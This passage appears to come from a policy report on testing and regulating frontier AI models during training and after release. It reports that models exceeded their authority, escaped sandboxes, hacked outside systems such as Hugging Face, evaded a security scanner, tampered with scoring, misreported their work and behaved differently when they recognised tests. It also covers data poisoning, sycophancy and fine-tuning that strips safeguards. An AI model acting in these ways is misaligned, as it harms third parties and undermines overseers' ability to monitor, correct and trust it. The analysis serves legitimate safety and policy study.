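Data curation can also change how a model tends to behave. The internet has many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model trained on them might do the same when given the role of an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

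A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the team had generated no documents.

Later fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in the last 1% of the initial training, so a developer could try this without retraining from scratch. Adding the documents lowered average capability scores by 2 to 4 points.

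The mechanism is less straightforward than it appears from these figures. A model given extra stories about misbehaving AI did slightly worse at first, as expected, but after fine-tuning it did better than the ordinary model. The tests used two-option questions, which are very different from the work of an AI agent, and the team did not use the kinds of reinforcement learning common at frontier companies.

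Filtering alone seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hazardous science depends on precise facts from a small set of documents, so filtering out those documents can keep a model from learning them. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text can be easier to trick into harmful answers than models that saw it.

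### Poisoned documents

An attacker can plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The behaviour was harmless, with the models producing gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

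Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, a developer cannot rely on the size of the dataset to dilute an attack. A filter for hazardous biology is not designed to catch these documents, and an ordinary evaluation can miss their effect because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears. Inspecting the data and its origins is therefore a safety measure in its own right.

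### Where filtering stops working

Curation is most valuable for open-weight models, because every copy lacks the knowledge the model never learned until someone adds it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and less well on very narrow topics.

Data curation cannot control what a search tool or a user supplies while the model is running. Rathi and Radford see some value in it even then, because a model that lacks the background has to reason at length about the material in front of it, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

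Harmless text can also give a model dangerous abilities. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English pages. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved. Hacking is the obvious worry, since much of it consists of ordinary programming and knowledge of how systems fail. A model trained without any of that material couldn't write or defend software.

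The same problem affects any dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the main loss was ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford propose avoiding this by offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users, but a company can do so only if it keeps its weights private, because everyone gets the same model when the weights are open.

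Some researchers are trying to train on dangerous material and remove the resulting knowledge afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers hazardous knowledge into a designated set of weights, which the developer can then remove. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest, and it coped better with mislabelled documents. AE Studio (2026), which worked with Anthropic on a similar method, says its model behaved as if it had never learned the removed subjects, even after simulated attackers tried to train them back in. Thinking Machines Lab, which already releases its models' weights, describes research into the same separation in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). All of these methods still require someone to decide which knowledge is dangerous, and in subjects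 like cybersecurity there may be no clean way to separate it from the rest.

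## Testing before release and harm that occurs before release

Even a company that filters its data carefully has to test the model to find out what the model has learned. The company can start testing long before training ends, using the snapshots it saves during training, called checkpoints. Staff can compare each checkpoint with earlier ones and return to an earlier one if something has gone wrong.

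### Changing a training run

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, staff saw signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards on practice tasks without doing them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, and changed the practice tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

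Losing three days is a minor setback. Anthropic did not notice until late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack. By spring 2026 its staff were producing practice tasks faster than they could check them, so in April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because they were broken, wrongly set up or easy to cheat on, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated monitors.

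Anthropic also tested how faulty tasks affect a model by deliberately training one on 80 real practice tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the incidents described below, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did nothing as serious, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that faults in training can cause dangerous behaviour, although this model was exposed to faulty tasks much more heavily than a model should be in a normal run.

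Capability tests can interrupt training too. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model with that rating can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

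By then the company was also dealing with a break-in by its own models. The two events led it to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and to hold back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The large run restarted on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

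OpenAI still released Astra to the public, but it changed the model's training conditions because of the test result. If OpenAI had waited until the end of training to run the test, it would have found the same hacking ability only after the model had spent weeks in a less secure environment.

### Stopping a release

The last test before release matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights. OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss. Chief executive Sam Altman explained the second delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to Samaa TV.

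OpenAI has also held back a model whose release it could have reversed. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and in others it went beyond its task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* does not identify.

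Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh the new model's persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions when it decided to pause the release. The model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task got hard, which is useful in a model meant to work with little supervision.

Tests clearly changed a decision in this case, since the company gave up a launch planned for the following month because of how the model behaved. The case is weaker evidence of what a legal duty to test would achieve, because OpenAI set the standard and applied it to itself. Another tester might have judged differently. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

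Jain also said that OpenAI holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but OpenAI still had the model. Several unreleased models had already caused problems that year.

### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

The most serious case began during training. In May and June, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that copies of these models, working on separate tasks, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the messages and let tests of the models' hacking ability resume.

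During those tests, from July 10, the models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for its internal messaging. One research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable OpenAI model, played a smaller part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and on July 21 the company announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

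OpenAI then shut down the main model and encrypted its weights. Besides pausing training, it began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the monitors raise the most severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models.

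The records of the training run are a strong argument for testing early. OpenAI reviewed them afterwards and found that, as training went on, the model probed the limits of its environment more and more often and unauthorised messages increased. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

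OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments in all three cases. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

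In the first case, a model took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In the second, a model put malicious software online that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. In the third, a model broke into a company's online application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

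Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its search began, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the end of August it was also blaming the models' behaviour, saying they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal.

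Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A model it was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

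OpenAI's tighter controls did not prevent another failure on September 20, this time during training. A research model got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company permanently ended that model's training. It also paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its systems.

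Older incidents were still coming to light that month. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes several, most of which had not yet caused real-world harm. OpenAI had found 53 cases in which images supplied by ChatGPT users had been posted on image-hosting sites without authorisation. Its models had also obtained non-public files from Services Australia, the agency that delivers health and welfare payments, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency.

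Many of these incidents happened because testers were checking models for dangerous capabilities. They had removed the models' usual protections, as is common in such tests, and ran the models on difficult hacking tasks thousands of times. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The public version of a model can therefore be much safer than the version in the laboratory.

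Giving models tasks that may be impossible adds to the danger. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages came from that unsolved group. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to check before each test that the environment is sealed. A law that required dangerous-capability tests during training but set no rules on containment could cause more such incidents.

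### Internal use

A model that has finished training can do similar things while working for the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods that the company gave to a limited group of employees. It behaved in ways that the tests before internal use had not caught. In one exercise it had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case it deliberately evaded a security scanner while trying to get at other systems' private answers.

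OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that covers a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use (*Safety overview*, 2026). That evaluation might have caught some of these problems, but the company learned what to test for by watching people use the model.

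Internal use of AI agents is already extensive. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. These agents can have access to code and internal systems that ordinary customers never see.

A rule triggered by release does not apply to any of this. A strict training-stage rule would cover the incident of September 20 and the first unauthorised messages in May, because both happened during training. It would not cover what employees or testers did with a model afterwards. A broad rule would cover that too, if it counted a model the company never plans to release as still being built. That condition matters because OpenAI (2026) described the main model in the Hugging Face incident as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release.

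European law has a gap here, because duties under the AI Act depend on whether a model is on the market or intended for it. Two companies could run the same dangerous test and have different obligations because only one planned to sell its model. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that incidents in a test environment may therefore fall outside the Act. Huijts also finds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has limited application to a model that isn't part of a regulated service.

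Some American proposals also have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only incidents that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) That would exclude the Hugging Face break-in and all three of Anthropic's cases from the reporting requirement. The bill was drafted before any of these incidents were disclosed.

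The voluntary accord of September 29 between AI company leaders and President Trump is broader. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it calls for monitoring during both training and deployment, and for measures to stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.

The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives deals with internal use more directly. It does not count internal use as deployment, but it would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control over a model, whether or not the company has deployed it.

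The Act also provides for quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. Regulators could use these to track changes in a company's practices, but the summaries would come too slowly to stop an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Ten weeks passed between the models' first unauthorised message, on May 12, and OpenAI's public admission on July 21, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

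## Whether test results predict behaviour after release

A model can pass every test its developer runs and still misbehave after release, even if nobody changes it. Its failures may be so rare that none appeared in the tests. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. More tests help to find rare failures, but they do little good if the model detects that each one is a test.

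### The rule of three

Suppose the company that built Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, sends it 10,000 requests and gets no harmful answers. Larch may still occasionally give harmful answers, and a short calculation shows how often this could happen.

Call the failure rate p. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − p. If the requests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance that n requests all go well is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

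(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. If people use Larch 10 million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The company would need 30 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The company might accept 3,000 rude answers a day, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen would be too many.

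The calculation holds only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't. The 10,000 tests might be 100 prompts run 100 times each. If Larch's failures depend entirely on the prompt, the repeats add no information, so the company effectively has 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or up to 300,000 failures a day.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are long programming tasks, and the company tested only short conversations. Larch could pass every test and still fail all of those tasks, 100,000 times a day. Testing ten times as many short conversations wouldn't reveal the failures. People also find new uses for a system after release. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, and argue that tests before release cannot fully predict how a system will behave among real users.

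Many safety tests deliberately differ from real use, because testers write prompts that are likely to make the model fail. A clean record on these prompts is reassuring, but any failures are hard to convert into a failure rate for the public. The results also depend on detecting the failures. If the grading software misses half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

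### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for the difference by getting more information from each prompt.

Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that normally draws a refusal may draw a harmful answer once in a million attempts. A single pass or fail result can't show how often this happens, so the team measured the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt. This rarely took a million attempts, because a developer can calculate the probability of a particular sentence from the probability the model assigns to each successive word.

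The team then examined how the risk from the most dangerous prompt grows as the number of prompts increases. These invented figures follow the pattern it found:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous prompt draws a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10^−8) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (10^−6) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 (10^−4.5) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 (10^−3.4) |

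Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, so the logarithm of the probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. A developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts can therefore estimate the last two rows. Jones and colleagues made such estimates by fitting this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in each test set.

They tried the method on prompts that an AI model had written to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the worse error because they falsely reassure developers. They also found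 that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small risks add up.

A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is 100 failures, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they did not check this because it would have cost too much.

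Their forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives after release. The method can make up for a small sample but not for an unrepresentative one, and attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would quickly make a sample unrepresentative.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It undermines the assumption that tests resemble use. Testers may not notice it, because a scenario that looks realistic to the people who wrote it can still contain a detail that shows the model it is a test.

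Awareness of being evaluated is now very common in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed this problem in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

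Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, on a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The investigator needed to read the internal activity because models don't always say that they suspect a test, as Anthropic had found with Mythos 5.

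Awareness of being tested may also be highest in the tests that matter most. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour tests. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

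#### How much awareness changes behaviour

A model could suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. In their post, cheema objects that Anthropic publishes little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Google's Gemini 4 Argon raises the same question. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the model's awareness is much higher than before and that the evidence on how this affects its behaviour is mixed. In one passage of reasoning he quotes, Argon rejected a plan to hijack a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

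The best way to measure the effect is to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the test the same. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing a pattern of internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that this reduced how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested from about 80% of the time to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

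This suggests that the model's clean record depended partly on recognising the tests. If so, Anthropic could have repeated the original tests any number of times without finding the problem, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound that kept falling but was wrong. The experiment is weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because suppressing a pattern of internal activity can disrupt a model in other ways, and Sonnet 4.5 is much older than Mythos 5.2.

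Training a model to behave better can also make it more aware that it is being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Longterm Wiki describes training that cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise looks too small to explain most of the improvement, unless o3 often recognised tests without mentioning it.

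XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic have a similar disagreement over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. After Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during AISI's hacking tests, both organisations compared it with other models and found it the most aggressive. Without an experiment that separates the effect of training from the effect of recognising the evaluation, a developer can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement will last after release.

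Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers conclude that bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

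A clean test result deserves less trust if the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, expects such suspicion to become harder to detect, because more capable models should also be better at hiding it.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way to address both problems is to reuse real scenarios instead of inventing them. OpenAI has developed a method for this called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports tests of the method on four models in the GPT-5 series.

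The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing banned sexual content. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

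GPT-5.2 almost never mistook these simulations for tests. The team measured this in three ways:

| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, called it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasoned about who was overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

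The copy of GPT-5.2 spotted ordinary tests of ability just as easily, recognising at least 98.9% of them. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

The figures for real and simulated conversations are close, but they are averages over all kinds of chat. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter asked whether the remaining awareness of being tested is concentrated in the situations that matter for safety, which the averages would not show.

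#### Accuracy of the forecasts

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often behaviours would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, though the forecasts included a software change made after the model's release.

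Deployment simulation predicted large changes in banned content better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve.

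Deployment simulation did less well against the simple alternative of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better overall on the measure the team had chosen in advance. The advantage was clearer among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where simulation was closer for 8. Developers most want to predict these cases, but they can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

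The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. With 10 million daily uses, Larch would have expected 170 cases a day and seen more than 3,500.

Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of that software, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference. The method would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

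Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. When a model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

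#### Rare failures again

The rule of three assumes that tests resemble real use. Real conversations meet that assumption much better than invented ones do, but sample size still limits how rare a failure the tests can detect. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million uses a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times a day.

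A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but with Larch it would happen about once a day. OpenAI therefore recommends using deployment simulation alongside adversarial tests and targeted searches for rare dangers. To make rare failures easier to find, Williams and colleagues suggest including more risky conversations in the sample and correcting the estimate to account for this.

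The method also depends on recognising misbehaviour. To detect some kinds, such as deception, the grading model has to read the tested model's reasoning. A future model whose reasoning is shorter or less honest could misbehave and still pass, even if the test conversations are realistic.

### Where the conversations come from

Deployment simulation needs records of people using an already deployed model. The company behind Larch could use conversations with Larch's predecessor, but if Larch is its first model, it has no such records. It also has no records of people using a new feature. If Larch can run a company's accounts and its predecessor could only answer questions about them, the old conversations will contain very few requests to run accounts.

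Internal use can supply some of the missing data. OpenAI simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.5 with data from about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 as a programming agent. But employees of an AI company aren't typical users, and few of them are trying to make the model do harm. A limited early release would give a better sample, though it would expose some of the public to the model before the test is complete.

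Outside testers usually can't see these records, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for data two to three years old, but OpenAI found that accuracy fell most where use had changed most, especially for technical work and agents. WildChat could also be collected only because OpenAI had already released the models it records.

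A training-stage rule could still require these forecasts. Under the broad reading, a company would run the simulation on the finished model. Under the strict reading, it could use a late snapshot, though later training might change the results. Either way, it would need conversations with an earlier model, which it would have no duty to keep after releasing that model. It could check its forecasts only by measuring how often the new model misbehaves in real use after release, when the rule would no longer apply.

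## Fine-tuning and other changes to a model's weights after testing

All these tests and forecasts rest on the assumption that the public will use the model the company tested. A test result describes the behaviour of one set of weights. If the company behind Larch tests it in March and someone trains it further in June, the June model has different weights, and the March results are evidence about it only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

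Test results often still hold after fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes Larch to write discharge letters, Larch will probably still know French and algebra. But training for one task can also change behaviour on others, including what Larch refuses to do, because it adjusts weights that serve many purposes at once. The amount of training is a poor guide to how much that behaviour will change.

The weights of a released model can change in three ways. The developer can update the model. Customers can fine-tune it through an interface by uploading examples, which the developer uses to train a private copy on its own servers. The customers can then use that copy, but they never hold its weights. If the original model's weights are open, anyone can download the model and train it as they like. A developer can test its own updates before users get them, and it can inspect customers' data or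 test their private copies.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, each involving new post-training. The update that began rolling out on April 24, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

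Before launch, OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Staff experienced in designing model behaviour also talked to the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

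None of the tests that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against favourable numbers and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

User ratings were an especially weak check on this update. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It then relied partly on the same kind of votes to judge the updated model, which would tend to score well because it had been trained to win users' approval. OpenAI had also tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial, but the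 harm may have come from combining them.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use and feedback could see that something was wrong. That night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the weights and still had the old ones.

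A training-stage rule might have covered this update if it treated new post-training as a new period of building, but it probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI tested the update before release, and a duty limited to catastrophic risk, like the main duties in the American bills, would not have required a test for sycophancy. The company found the problem by watching the model in use. It has since said it will add sycophancy to its launch tests and block launches over behaviour such as deception, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

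### Safeguards lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by customers drew attention soon after OpenAI began to offer it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's interface, and also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a score of 5, the most harmful.

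| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
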